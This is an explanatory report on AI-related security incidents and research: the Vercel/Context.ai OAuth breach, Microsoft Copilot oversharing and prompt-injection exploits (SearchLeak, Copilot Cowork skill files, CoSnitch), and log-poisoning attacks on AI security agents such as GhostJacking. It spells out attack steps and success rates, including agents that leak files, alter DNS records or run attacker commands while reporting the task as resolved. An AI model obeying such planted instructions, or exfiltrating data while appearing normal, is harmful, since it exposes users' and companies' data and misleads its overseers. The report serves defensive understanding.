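Context.ai wrote that Vercel "is not a Context customer". It said that at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, and that Vercel's own OAuth settings appeared to have allowed this. In its bulletin, Vercel traced the incident to a small outside AI tool whose compromise may have affected hundreds of users at many organisations, but did not discuss the permissions its employee had granted or the settings that allowed them. CyberScoop reported that Vercel declined to answer questions. The two accounts are compatible, but each company mostly left out its own part in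 the incident.

The employee gave an outside company wide access to a work account. Neither company has published the permission scopes, so it's unclear exactly how much of this access was unnecessary. A tool for making presentations might need only a few documents, but agents that act in a user's other applications need more, and approving everything is the easiest way to make the product work. It isn't known whether Vercel had a rule against this, or whether anyone had told the employee about it.

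The security company OX Security thinks the employee began by installing Context.ai's Chrome extension, according to The Hacker News. The extension, which Google removed from the Chrome store on 27 March, requested permission to read the user's Google Drive files. It used a different application identifier from the one in Vercel's bulletin, so an administrator who searched only for the bulletin's identifier could have missed a second Context.ai connection.

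Context.ai failed to protect the tokens it held. In March it called in CrowdStrike, told one affected customer and shut down the AWS environment along with the product, but it didn't learn until April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had taken the tokens. Shutting down the servers would not by itself have cancelled the copied tokens, and Context.ai doesn't mention revoking them in March. Revoking them all then as a precaution might have stopped the thief, depending on how soon the thief had used them.

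Vercel's administrators bear more responsibility than the employee because they could have prevented the grant with a setting that covered every employee and every unfamiliar tool. In a company with hundreds of staff, somebody will eventually approve too much, and administrators can plan for that. Vercel was also responsible for what happened afterwards, because taking over one employee's account should not have given the attacker access to customers' passwords. Vercel has not explained which internal permissions made that possible.

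The ordinary checks on suppliers would probably have missed Context.ai. Companies usually examine a supplier's security before they sign a contract, but here there was no contract. Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* therefore attributes the breach to a "definition gap" rather than a gap in procurement. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security, which sells software for finding such connections, said the attack needed no new AI technique, but that agent platforms make the problem worse because young companies with immature security collect many broad grants. Context.ai fits this description better than Drift does, since it held the tokens so that its agents could work in other applications. However, the thief used the token without those agents.

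### Letting administrators decide

Administrators of Google Workspace can decide what happens when an employee tries to connect an application that they haven't reviewed. Google offers three settings:

| Setting for unreviewed applications | What the employee can do | Likely effect on a sign-up to AI Office Suite |
|---|---|---|
| Allow any application (the default) | Sign in and approve access to Google data that administrators have not restricted | The broad grant goes through |
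| Allow basic sign-in only | Sign in, sharing only a name, email address and profile picture | The employee gets an account, but the agents can't reach Google mail or files |
| Allow none | Ask an administrator for access, if the company accepts such requests | Nothing happens until an administrator approves |

Context.ai's description of Vercel's settings fits the default, though Vercel hasn't confirmed that it used the default. Allowing only basic sign-in would have stopped this attack, and the employee could still have tried the product by uploading files by hand.

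Administrators can give an application they have reviewed full trust, access to unrestricted services only, or access to a list of named scopes, or they can block it completely. Listing scopes matches access most closely to a tool's needs, so an administrator could let a calendar assistant read appointments and nothing else. Administrators can also restrict a whole service, such as Google Drive, so that only approved applications can use it, or restrict only the scopes Google considers high-risk, such as those for reading mail or deleting files.

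Microsoft has moved further towards requiring an administrator's approval. In 2025 it announced that employees would by default have to ask an administrator before letting outside applications read the company's files and sites. The current default also covers reading mail. Microsoft (2026) extended it to further mail and calendar-server permissions from June 2026, but left existing approvals in place, so a grant an employee made earlier lasts until somebody revokes it. By contrast, when a Google administrator restricts a service, Google revokes the tokens of every application the company hasn't trusted.

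This protects the company but can also disrupt work. An application that a sales team has used for years may stop working overnight, and a correction can take up to 24 hours to take effect. Employees who want a new tool have to wait for a decision. According to Google's *Review & manage third-party app access requests*, the administrator sees who asked, which departments they work in and what data the application has requested before. Google drops a request from the list if nobody acts on it within six months. In a company where staff try a new AI tool every week, somebody has to spend time reviewing these requests. Employees who get no answer may instead paste company documents into a personal account, which creates no token but leaves the company with no record of where the documents went.

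An administrator's approval doesn't guarantee safety. An administrator might well have approved Context.ai, which was a legitimate company with a working product. But an administrator is more likely than the employee to cut the scopes, and the employer would at least know that the connection existed.

Companies that let employees grant access themselves can still review those grants afterwards. Google's console lists the applications that have accessed company data, with the number of users and the services each one requested. An application usually appears there within two days of the grant. Trend Micro suggests revoking any that nobody has used for 90 days. Following this advice could have led Vercel to revoke the Context.ai grant if the employee had tried the suite once and forgotten it, but not if the employee was still using it.

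### The aftermath and the new defaults

Vercel first contacted a "limited subset" of customers and told them to replace their secrets at once. It then searched more of its records for signs of the intruder and unusual reading of variables. On 22 and 23 April it reported a small number of additional compromised accounts, as well as the apparently unrelated ones. On 16 October 2026, almost six months after the disclosure, it said its remedial work was complete and closed the incident without publishing the number of affected customers.

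Within a day or so of the disclosure, Vercel's command-line tool began marking new variables as sensitive by default for live sites and for previews, the test copies that developers share before a release. Developers could still opt out, and variables used on a developer's own machine could not yet be marked as sensitive. Existing variables had to be dealt with separately, and marking one as sensitive did not protect a value the thief had already read.

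In July Vercel partly closed a smaller leak. Programs sometimes print their settings while Vercel builds them, and the build logs record this output. Vercel now hides sensitive values of 32 characters or more in those logs (Healey, 2026, *Build logs now redact Sensitive Environment Variable values*), but shorter passwords can still appear.

Vercel has since replaced the sensitive setting with a choice between two types of environment variable. Vercel's *Config and Secret environment variables*, updated in late August, explains that team members with access can read a Config value after saving it, but nobody can read a saved Secret. Secrets now also work on developers' own machines. The new labels are clearer because a developer can more easily recognise a payment key as a secret than decide whether it counts as sensitive.

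Secrets are less convenient because a developer who has lost the original can't look it up and has to issue a new one. Variables created by another company's integration are even harder to protect. The customer must disconnect the integration, replace its secrets, reconnect it and redeploy every project that uses it.

The same update also removed a protection that let teams require every new variable for live sites and previews to be sensitive. Vercel deprecated this policy because it also hid harmless settings, according to the company's *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types*. A new optional policy requires live sites to use different secrets from test versions, which limits the damage when a test secret leaks. But the new policy doesn't stop a developer from saving a database password as Config, where an intruder with the same access as the one in April could read it.

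## Microsoft 365 Copilot: data leaking through a workplace assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It answers questions from a company's own mail, files and chats. Companies pay for 15 million Copilot seats, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). A company that adopts Copilot usually keeps its documents with Microsoft already, whereas Vercel's employee gave an outside vendor access to a work account. The risk with Copilot is that it shows the company's documents to the wrong person or sends them out of the company.

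Copilot can show documents to the wrong person even when the software has no flaw, because it can find files that somebody shared too widely years ago. In early 2026 a programming error also let it summarise emails that companies had labelled confidential, which affected real customers but involved no attacker. Security companies published SearchLeak and the Copilot Cowork leak in 2026. Both were demonstrations by researchers, with no known thefts that used them.

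### How Copilot answers a question

Suppose an employee asks Copilot what a client agreed about delivery dates. Going by Microsoft's description, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. Copilot receives the question in an app such as Word or Outlook.
2. It searches the company's data for relevant material and adds what it finds to the question. Microsoft calls this grounding.
3. A language model writes an answer from the combined text.
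4. Copilot checks the answer for security, compliance and privacy, sometimes with further searches, and shows it to the employee.

Copilot searches with the employee's own permissions, and Microsoft stresses that it can access only what the signed-in user can open. This avoids the problem with shared agents at ServiceNow, where a user could use permissions she didn't have.

Copilot still has access to far more data than it needs. The question about delivery dates might need only two emails, but Copilot can search the employee's whole mailbox, her chats and every file anyone has shared with her. This access is on by default for licensed users, though they can switch it off for questions that don't need it.

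The search also exposes Copilot to prompt injection, because an email from a stranger can match the question as well as a contract can.

### Files nobody knew were open

In SharePoint, where many companies keep their files, a document normally inherits its permissions from its folder, and the folder from its site. Suppose a personnel manager set up a site in 2019 and shared it with "Everyone except external users", a built-in group that contains all employees. Every salary list her department saved there afterwards would be open to the whole company. Few people would notice, because nobody outside the department would have a reason to look.

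Copilot inherits each employee's permissions, including permission to read those salary lists. An employee who asks how pay in her team compares with pay elsewhere in the company may get an answer based on those lists, even if she has never heard of the site. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* gives a similar example and calls oversharing the largest data security risk for companies that deploy Copilot. It explains that Copilot makes existing access far more visible without expanding it. SharePoint's ordinary search could already find such files, but an employee had to guess the right search terms and read through the results herself.

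According to Microsoft, most oversharing comes from settings rather than bad intentions. For example, a company may leave the default sharing option on "everyone", or the permissions on a folder may stop matching those on its site. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* describes folders that more people can open than the restricted library that contains them. An administrator who checked only the library would think the files were safe.

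The problem seems to be widespread. Varonis' *2025 State of Data Security Report* covers 1,000 organisations, of which 90% had sensitive files that every employee could reach through Copilot. The average organisation had more than 25,000 sensitive folders open to all its staff. Varonis sells software that finds and closes such folders, and the 90% figure doesn't show how serious the exposure was at each organisation. The report also calculates that a company with 2,000 employees would have over 200,000 chances a week to expose data, but this is just the number of questions the employees would ask. Another vendor, Concentric AI, found that 16% of business-critical data in the average Microsoft 365 system was overshared, according to Petri. This is compatible with Varonis' 90% figure, which counts organisations rather than data.

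Petri's title blames permissions, and they are the cause. Correcting them also protects the files from people who don't use Copilot. But many companies had been relying, perhaps without realising it, on these files being hard to find. A company that switched on Copilot without checking its permissions removed that protection. Microsoft made both the sharing options and the assistant, so it shares the responsibility with its customers.

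A dishonest employee gains more from this than an honest one. In DTEX's tests, the researchers already knew which sales records they wanted from Salesforce. With Copilot, an employee, or a thief who has taken over an employee's account, can find data without knowing what exists or where it is. Abnormal AI's *The Insider With an AI Accomplice* (2026) gives the example of an insider who types "Pull the salary data into one place." Abnormal AI sells software that looks for such behaviour and offers no real cases or measurements, but the argument follows from how Copilot works.

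Investigators would look for such searches in the company's audit log, but Neowin reported in 2025 that some file access through Copilot had not been logged until Microsoft fixed the flaw (*Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures*).

Companies can reduce oversharing by correcting permissions, but somebody has to find the files first and ask their owners who needs them. Restricted Content Discovery is faster, because it lets an administrator hide a whole SharePoint site from Copilot. But it doesn't correct the permissions, so an employee who has a link to a salary list may still be able to open it. Honest employees also lose any useful answers Copilot could have drawn from the site. Neither measure is permanent, since employees keep creating sites, joining groups and sending sharing links.

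### Confidential mail in Copilot's answers

Companies can also protect individual documents and emails with sensitivity labels such as "Confidential". An administrator can then bar Copilot from using labelled material by setting up a data loss prevention policy, a rule that restricts what people and programs can do with it. This helps only if employees or software apply the labels, and Varonis found labelled files at one in ten companies.

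Office365ITPros tested the rule with a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny". When asked about the project, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. The answer revealed only that such an email existed.

In January 2026 the rule failed for some customers. Copilot was using confidential messages in Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders, although other folders seemed unaffected. Customers reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" in its advisory of 3 February, and a fix was reaching customers' systems by 10 February. Office365ITPros already had the fix when it ran its test.

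No outsider could use this error alone to steal anything. The messages were in users' own folders, so Copilot was usually showing users emails they had written themselves. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* describes Copilot summarising these messages in its chat.

The error could still do harm, because a summary may not keep the label of the email it draws on. An executive might ask Copilot for an overview of the month's work, paste it into a message to the whole department, and not notice that one sentence came from a confidential draft about redundancies. Neither Office365ITPros nor ITPro describes a case like this, and one would be hard to find afterwards because the executive would appear to have written the sentence herself.

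The fix restored the rule but did not show how long the fault had existed. Office365ITPros asked whether it had been there from the start or came in with a later change, and called on Microsoft to publish an explanation. It also questioned Microsoft's testing, since sent messages normally end up in Sent Items and checking a confidential one there is an easy test.

A company can run this test itself by labelling an invented message, saving copies in several folders and asking Copilot about it. It would need to repeat the test from time to time, because Microsoft changes Copilot on its own servers and an update could break a rule that worked before.

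### SearchLeak: a link that gave Copilot instructions

The precedent for outside attacks on Copilot is EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that an outsider's email could get Copilot to send internal data to the outsider's server without a click. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before any known misuse. A year later, researchers at Varonis found SearchLeak, which needed one click.

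Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, describes how the attack combined three weaknesses in the search page of Copilot's enterprise version. The page could take a search from the address of a link, so that one person could send another a ready-made search. But Copilot treated the words in the address as instructions as well as search terms. The attack then worked like this:

1. The victim clicks a link to Copilot's search page that contains the attacker's instructions.
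2. Copilot follows the instructions with the victim's permissions. It finds an email and puts the subject line into the address of an image.
3. The victim's browser tries to load the image while Copilot is still writing its answer.
4. The page lets the browser load images only from approved sites. The image address therefore points to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which is on the list, and asks Bing to fetch a picture from the attacker's server.
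5. Bing requests the picture, and the attacker reads the subject line in the address that Bing asked for.

Copilot's safeguard for the third step turned any image in an answer into harmless text, but only after the answer was complete. By then, the browser had already sent its request. The list of approved sites also failed, because it limited where the victim's browser could go but didn't apply to Bing's servers.

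The attacker didn't need an account at the victim's company, only for an employee with enterprise Copilot to click the link. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so phishing filters were unlikely to flag it, The Next Web noted. Taler advises users to inspect links that contain long, encoded text, but many genuine links contain it too.

The example attack in Varonis's report steals one email's subject line, which contains a security code. That may be enough for a thief who already has the victim's password for another service. He can try to log in, wait for the service to email a code, and use Copilot to read it.

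Taler adds that the attack could have reached the text of emails, meeting notes, and files in SharePoint and OneDrive, which is plausible because the search covers all of them. But a web address can hold only a limited amount of text, so copying a long report would have taken many requests. The attack was better suited to stealing codes, passwords and short facts than whole archives.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, published on 4 June 2026, rates the flaw as critical but scores it 6.5 out of 10, which is medium on the standard scale. The score is lower because the victim had to click and the attacker could read data but not change or destroy it. The score may therefore understate the danger to a company worried about leaks.

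Microsoft marks the flaw as not exploited. It fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything, but it doesn't explain in its notice what it changed. Taler points out that the attack needed all three weaknesses, so correcting any one of them would have stopped it.

### Copilot Cowork and messages to oneself

Copilot's search page finds and summarises information, while Copilot Cowork carries out tasks, such as preparing a document or sending an email. Copilot Cowork works across Outlook, Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive with the user's permissions. It can run on Anthropic's models, but it is a separate product from Claude Cowork, the Anthropic agent in DTEX's tests.

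According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot Cowork asks for permission before sending an email or posting a message in Teams. But in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (May 2026), the security company PromptArmor reported that when the recipient was the user herself, the agent sent the message without asking, and she had no setting to change this.

The exception can let data leave the company even when a message goes only to the user herself, because emails and Teams messages can contain images stored on outside websites. When the user opens such a message, her app requests the images, and their addresses can carry data out, as in SearchLeak.

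PromptArmor built an attack around a skill, a file of instructions that teaches the agent a type of task. Employees can find skills online and upload them. The researchers added 5 malicious lines to a skill file of 81 lines:

1. The user uploads the skill and asks Copilot Cowork to review her week's work.
2. The agent reads the skill. The planted lines describe a service that creates previews of documents and tell the agent to use it.
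3. The agent collects download links for the user's recent files. Anyone who has one of these links can download the file without logging in.
4. It sends the user a Teams message with images whose addresses contain the links.
5. She opens the message, and her app sends the links to the attacker, who downloads the files.

The attack worked in all five trials, though that is a small sample. The researchers first let Copilot Cowork choose between two Claude models, then repeated the attack on the stronger one, Claude Opus 4.7. It followed the same planted instructions and gave away more files, because the thorough searching that made it better at the weekly review also found more of what the user had worked on.

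In this demonstration, the attacker had to write or alter a skill that an employee would install. PromptArmor says malicious text on a web page or in another connected tool would also have worked. The files in the test contained financial and personal information, but the agent could have reached nearly anything the user could open.

An approval request would have helped only if it showed the user what she was approving. In PromptArmor's test, the agent's activity log showed that it had sent a Teams message but never displayed the malicious content, even when the researchers clicked on that step. A request that named only the recipient would have looked just as harmless. Scheduled tasks are riskier because the agent may repeat the weekly review with nobody watching.

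PromptArmor reports no real attacks and no fix. It presents the leak as a risk of the product's design, since sending the user a message and displaying an image are normal functions. Administrators can block file downloads from a SharePoint site, which stops the agent from obtaining the download links. But employees can then view the site's files only in a browser, and can't print them or open them in Word or Excel. Few companies would accept this for everyday documents, though it may suit a site that holds acquisition or payroll files.

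### Whether repairing each flaw is enough

Fixing Copilot's flaws one by one has worked better than its record might suggest. Researchers found EchoLeak and SearchLeak before any known attacker did. Microsoft could fix both for every customer at once, whereas each ServiceNow customer had to change its own settings to prevent the ticket attack. An attack that depends on several weaknesses also stops working when Microsoft removes one of them.

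But similar flaws keep appearing. In August 2026, Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) described another one-click attack, on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. It was the third Copilot flaw Varonis had published that year. The researchers found part of the attack by asking Copilot why a link could not run a prompt by itself. Copilot's explanations revealed a setting that was supposed to be disabled but still worked. Varonis had reported the flaw to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft did not finish fixing it until 18 August.

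| Attack | How the attacker's text got in | How the data got out | What the victim had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An email from outside | An image address, which a Teams service passed on | Ask Copilot a question that brought up the email |
| SearchLeak | A link to Copilot's search page | An image address, which Bing passed on | Click the link |
| Copilot Cowork | A skill file | Images in a message to the user | Use the skill and open the message |
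| CoSnitch | A link to Copilot Personal | Copilot's own function for reading web pages | Click the link |

EchoLeak and SearchLeak are especially similar. In both, the page blocked images from unknown sites, and the attacker got around this by having an approved Microsoft service fetch the address. Microsoft closed the first route in 2025, but a year later SearchLeak used another through Bing. Microsoft might have prevented SearchLeak if it had checked every approved site for the same weakness after EchoLeak.

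There is also less evidence about real misuse than Microsoft's "not exploited" suggests. Microsoft runs the service and is best placed to search its records for suspicious links. A customer would see only an employee opening a Microsoft page and a browser loading an image from Bing, both of which are routine. Widespread abuse is unlikely because no thefts are known, but a few careful attacks on chosen victims remain possible.

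Each of these attacks needed private data, untrusted text and a way to send the data out. A more lasting defence would remove one of the three from the assistant's design, but some are harder to give up than others.

Separating untrusted text from private data is the most thorough approach. Reddy and Gujral propose that Copilot answer from internal sources by default and include outsiders' messages only when the user asks for them. This would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would hinder ordinary work. For example, a salesperson who asks whether a client has accepted the latest offer needs Copilot to use both the client's email and the company's price list.

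The separation also depends on recognising which text is untrusted. SearchLeak's instructions arrived as if the victim had typed them, and the malicious lines in Copilot Cowork were in a skill file, which the agent is supposed to follow. Software that treated only incoming email as untrusted would have let both through. Making Copilot wait for the user to press a key before running a search from a link would help against SearchLeak and CoSnitch, but a hurried user might press it without reading the text.

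Blocking the route by which data leaves is more practical for an assistant that only answers questions, because people rarely need Copilot to load a picture from an unknown website in an answer. Reddy and Gujral expect a strict list of approved image sites to stop automatic leaks of this kind, but they didn't run experiments. They recommend allowing only the company's own sites, and by that standard Microsoft could have approved both Teams and Bing. The list protects the data only if no site on it will fetch an outside address on request. Removing outside images from Copilot's answers before they reach the browser would be simpler and safer.

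Outlook and Teams could likewise stop loading outside images in messages written by an agent. This would block the leak that PromptArmor demonstrated, with little inconvenience to users, but it wouldn't block every other route. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a separate route that PromptArmor found later, which let malicious code send data out of Copilot Cowork. Microsoft fixed it in August 2026. In *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Willison (2026) calls preventing such leaks the biggest challenge in designing agents.

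Preventing leaks is harder for Copilot Cowork than for the search page, because the agent's job includes sending things out, such as emails to clients. An employee can approve each message, but this only helps if she sees the full content. Otherwise, the company can only limit how much data there is to steal. PromptArmor mainly advises cutting excessive permissions across Microsoft 365, which is also the fix for the salary lists that everyone can open.

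## AI SOC analysts: security tools that read attackers' text and hold sensitive data

Copilot works with one employee's permissions, so an attack on it exposes what that employee can open. An AI analyst in a security operations centre (SOC) needs records from the whole company, because any employee's computer or account may become part of an investigation. It also reads more hostile text than an office assistant does, because attackers write some of what the logs contain.

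In demonstrations and laboratory tests, researchers have attacked AI SOC analysts and similar agents that manage cloud systems. The method with the most serious results is GhostJacking, which a security company presented in August 2026. According to PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands*, all the GhostJacking attacks were controlled tests, and nobody has confirmed one against a working business system.

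### One alert from start to finish

Patel describes the usual AI SOC analyst as a language model with tools and one or more service accounts. The tools connect it to four kinds of system. A SIEM (security information and event management system) collects logs from across the company. Software on employees' computers records which programs run and can cut a computer off from the network. A ticketing system holds past and current investigations, and threat-intelligence services keep lists of known malicious files and addresses.

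Suppose an alert reports that a payroll clerk's laptop ran an unknown program just after she opened an email attachment. The agent might handle it like this:

1. It searches the SIEM for the laptop's activity around that time and for the clerk's recent logins.
2. It looks up the clerk's job and access rights, and checks which security updates the laptop lacks.
3. It sends the program's fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, to a threat-intelligence service, along with the web address the program contacted.
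4. It reads the email and checks who else received it.
5. It writes a summary with a verdict and a recommended response.
6. If the company allows it, the agent disconnects the laptop or disables the clerk's account. Otherwise a human analyst decides.

The agent chooses these searches as it goes. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, describe the same cycle in agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. An alert starts the agent, which queries the logs over several rounds and then passes its solution to a person or another agent to carry out.

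### What the agent can see

An agent with these connections can read several kinds of sensitive information:

- **Credentials:** People sometimes type a password into the username box, and the record of the failed login then contains it. Programs also write keys and session tokens into their error messages.
- **Personal data:** Logs show when employees work, where they log in from and which websites they visit. An investigation may add their email.
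- **Internal network details:** The SIEM holds the names and addresses of servers and shows which machines connect to each other.
- **Unrepaired weaknesses:** Scan results list computers that lack security updates, and old tickets describe faults that nobody has fixed.

An intruder normally has to probe a network to map it and look for weaknesses, which can set off alarms. A copy of the agent's findings would save the intruder that work.

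The clerk's case might need only a few hours of logs from one laptop and a single email. But Patel writes that companies tend to start a trial by letting the agent read all logs and all cases, sometimes with rights to make changes "just for testing". Six months later the trial account is still in use, with the same rights. The financial firm's security agent read payroll data while the firm was investigating a phishing email, and the firm learned of the unapproved access only from an audit.

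Companies have a reason to give security agents broad access. An attack that begins on a laptop may continue on a server in another country, and an agent that has to request permission at each step loses much of its speed. Excess access is therefore harder to cut for a security agent than for a sales chatbot, which has no reason to read old support cases.

### Four ways the data can get out

The agent's answers can leak data even when no attacker is involved. An investigation summary usually goes into a ticket, which more people may be able to read than the original logs. If the summary quotes a log entry that contains a password, everyone who can read the ticket can see the password.

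The agent can also leak data through the queries it sends out. When it sends a suspicious web address to an outside service for checking, the service receives any password-reset code in the address. A suspicious file that the agent submits may turn out to be a confidential contract, and some services let other customers see what people submit.

An attacker could also add an outgoing query. *Log-To-Leak* (2026) tests instructions hidden in the description of a logging tool, which an agent reads along with the descriptions of the tools it needs. When the attack works, the agent copies the user's question, the data it retrieved and the answer it is preparing into a call to the logging tool. It then gives the user the answer, so the task appears normal. The tests did not involve security agents in particular, but a SOC's questions and answers would be an attractive target.

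If the agent runs on its vendor's servers, the vendor may also store the logs the agent retrieved, analysts' questions and the finished reports. A thief who broke into those servers could take data from many customers at once, as the Drift thieves did, and would get descriptions of each customer's weak points as well as any passwords in the logs. How much a thief could take depends largely on how long the vendor keeps the material.

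Finally, a dishonest analyst can ask the agent for more than the job needs. SOC analysts ordinarily ask which servers lack urgent updates, and the answer would be valuable to a criminal. If the agent works through a service account that can read everything, a junior analyst who handles one department's alerts could also ask about the chief executive's logins. Companies usually rely on the SOC to notice dishonest insiders, so somebody outside the team needs to review what its members ask the agent.

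### How outsiders write in a company's logs

Web servers log the requests they receive, often including those they refuse. Visitors supply some of the logged text, such as the address they request and the user agent, a label that identifies their browser. Login systems similarly record the usernames people try. Anyone on the internet can therefore put text into a company's logs without an account, and a language model that reads the logs may treat that text as an instruction.

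This route is easier for an attacker than planting an email for Copilot to find, because the email has to match a question that an employee happens to ask. A SOC agent looks for suspicious log entries, so the attacker only has to create one. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that a single request can contain both an attempted break-in and the text meant for the model. If the firewall blocks the request, it still logs the text.

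The attacker's text still has to reach the model in readable form, and logging systems may shorten it, encode it or drop it. In one of the three applications that Pasquini and colleagues attacked, they could insert text only into records of requested web addresses, where the encoding garbled it, but the attack still succeeded 82% of the time. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, presented at the DEF CON security conference in 2026, tested which attacker-written fields survive transfer into a SIEM in everyday use.

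Planted text can make an intrusion look harmless, so nobody investigates it. It can also lead analysts to investigate the wrong thing, direct the agent's tools or get data out of the company.

### Summaries that mislead the analyst

A researcher at Trustwave SpiderLabs, now part of the security company LevelBlue, gave three language models the role of a SOC assistant and asked each to summarise a separate log in which he had planted instructions. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes the results without naming the models.

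The first log came from a web server. The researcher put his text in the user agent, and the model reported a false source address for the visitor. The attack also worked when he put the text in the requested web address, which requires only a browser. The second log came from SSH, a service for logging in to a computer remotely. He put the text in the username of a failed login, and another model also reported a false address. Neither model's output mentioned the change.

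In the third test, the researcher made a failed Windows login appear to come from a payroll computer. The model named the wrong computer and advised the analyst to check the false address for malicious activity. A team that followed this advice might disconnect the payroll computer and spend hours examining it while the attacker worked elsewhere.

Windows recorded 120 characters in the username and another 120 in the domain name, far more than the researcher had expected, since the documentation he found limited usernames to 20. He reported this to Microsoft and withheld the third test until the company had replied. According to LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*, Microsoft decided that the problem did not meet its threshold for an immediate fix. That decision concerned overlong names in Windows event logs and doesn't mean that Microsoft considers prompt injection through logs harmless. Shorter names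 would leave less room for planted text in Windows logs but would not affect web logs.

These were small demonstrations, with one published response for each planted log and no defences. The models had no tools, so they could only write misleading text. The original entries stayed correct, and an analyst who opened them would have seen the true address.

Tenable, another security company, found the same weakness in Gemini Cloud Assist, a commercial product that explains logs to Google Cloud customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gemini Trifecta Highlights Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection* describes how the researchers planted text in the user agent field of a request to a mock victim's program. When the victim asked for a summary of the log, the text could make the assistant show a convincing link to a phishing page, according to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist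 Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025). The attacker could also potentially use other Google services connected to the assistant. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google had fixed the flaw by the end of September 2025.

An attacker could use a false contact address to obtain data without a phishing page. In Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, researchers planted instructions for a log summariser to refer the incident to an attacker's email address. An analyst who wrote to that address would give the attacker details of the investigation. The attack succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%) on five small open models.

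The attack succeeded in 60.4% of runs with ten log entries, one of them planted, but never in more than 1.2% with a hundred. In some of the larger tests, the summariser's search didn't retrieve the planted entry, so the model never read it. In others, the model read the entry and ignored it. The lower figure shouldn't reassure companies much, because an analyst investigating one alert usually narrows the logs to a small, relevant set.

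### GhostJacking: from false findings to harmful actions

In the GhostJacking tests, the agents could change systems as well as describe them. Tenet Security, an Israeli start-up that sells protection against rogue agents, presented the tests at DEF CON on 9 August 2026. It used Cursor and Claude Code, which are coding agents rather than commercial AI SOC analysts, but gave them work that a SOC might delegate, such as reviewing blocked requests.

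One test involved Cloudflare's firewall and the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of which machines handle a company's web and email traffic. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* gives the most detailed description:

1. The attacker sends a request that the firewall will block. Its user agent contains text that looks like a security scanner's finding about the company's DNS records.
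2. The firewall blocks the request and logs the text.
3. An employee asks the agent to review the blocked requests.
4. The agent reads the log through one connection. Through another, which lets it make changes, it alters the DNS records to correct the supposed fault.
5. The company's web and email traffic goes to the attacker, and the agent reports that it has resolved the problem.

The attack succeeded nine times out of ten against Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from early 2026. A successful attacker could read email sent to the company until somebody corrected the records.

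Datadog, a monitoring service, gives companies a key that lets their websites send it error reports. Visitors can find the key in a site's code, and Tenet found more than 2,700 such keys. An attacker can use one to submit a false alert that recommends a command. In a second test, an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, and the agent ran the command, which sent out secrets and cloud credentials, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*.

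The third test used two agents, Seer and Cursor. Seer belongs to Sentry, which collects errors from programs. Tenet sent Sentry a false error report with a harmful fix, and Seer included the fix in its analysis. Cursor then accepted the fix as Seer's conclusion and ran the attacker's program. As in the ServiceNow ticket attack, the second agent had no sign that the request began with an outsider.

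Estimates of how many companies are exposed vary widely. Tenet identified at least 48 organisations with a Cloudflare set-up that might be susceptible, six of them in the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable, but that figure appears to rest on how many of them use Cloudflare (42%) or Datadog (48%). Tenet's count is a much better guide, because a company that uses these services is exposed only if it also connects an agent that reads the logs and can do something harmful.

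Defenders could detect the attack in the Cloudflare case, though the magazine also writes that they can't, because the agent uses access it already has. Most companies seldom change the DNS records for their main domain, so they could set an alarm for any change, whoever makes it.

Tenet reported its findings to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry in June. It says the three companies accept that they can't close this route from their side. A firewall log has to record what the attacker sent, or it would be of little use to investigators. The company that connects an agent to the log decides whether that agent can also change the company's DNS records.

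### Two larger experiments

Demonstrations show that an attack is possible but give little idea of how often it would work. Pandey and Bhujang measured the success rate of attacks on gpt-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. They tested all 48 combinations of four kinds of planted text, four levels of defence and three tasks (classifying log entries, summarising them and recommending a response).

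For each combination, they generated 200 artificial log entries and planted text in the 120 that recorded attacks. They counted an attempt as successful if it changed the model's output in the attacker's favour. The model had no tools or confidential data, so the experiment measured misleading advice rather than leaks.

| Defence | Classifying | Summarising | Recommending a response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
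| None | 21% | 38% | 21% | 26.6% |
| Labels that mark log fields as untrusted | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17.3% |
| Labels and a filter for suspicious words | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13.2% |
| Labels and a fixed set of permitted answers | 12% | 16% | 8% | 11.8% |

Summarising was the riskiest task at every level of defence. The model must decide what matters and how to word it, so planted text has more decisions to influence. Pandey and Bhujang note that a summary can mislead by leaving something out, even if it contains no false verdict, which makes the attack hard to detect automatically. This is awkward for SOCs because summaries are one of the main things they want from a language model.

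The averages understate the danger because they include blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions and text disguised as encoded data, both of which almost never worked. An attacker who knew this research would choose one of the two more successful kinds of text, which claimed to come from someone in authority or imitated the structure of the log. The average success rate for those two kinds was about 51% without a defence and 24% with the strongest defence.

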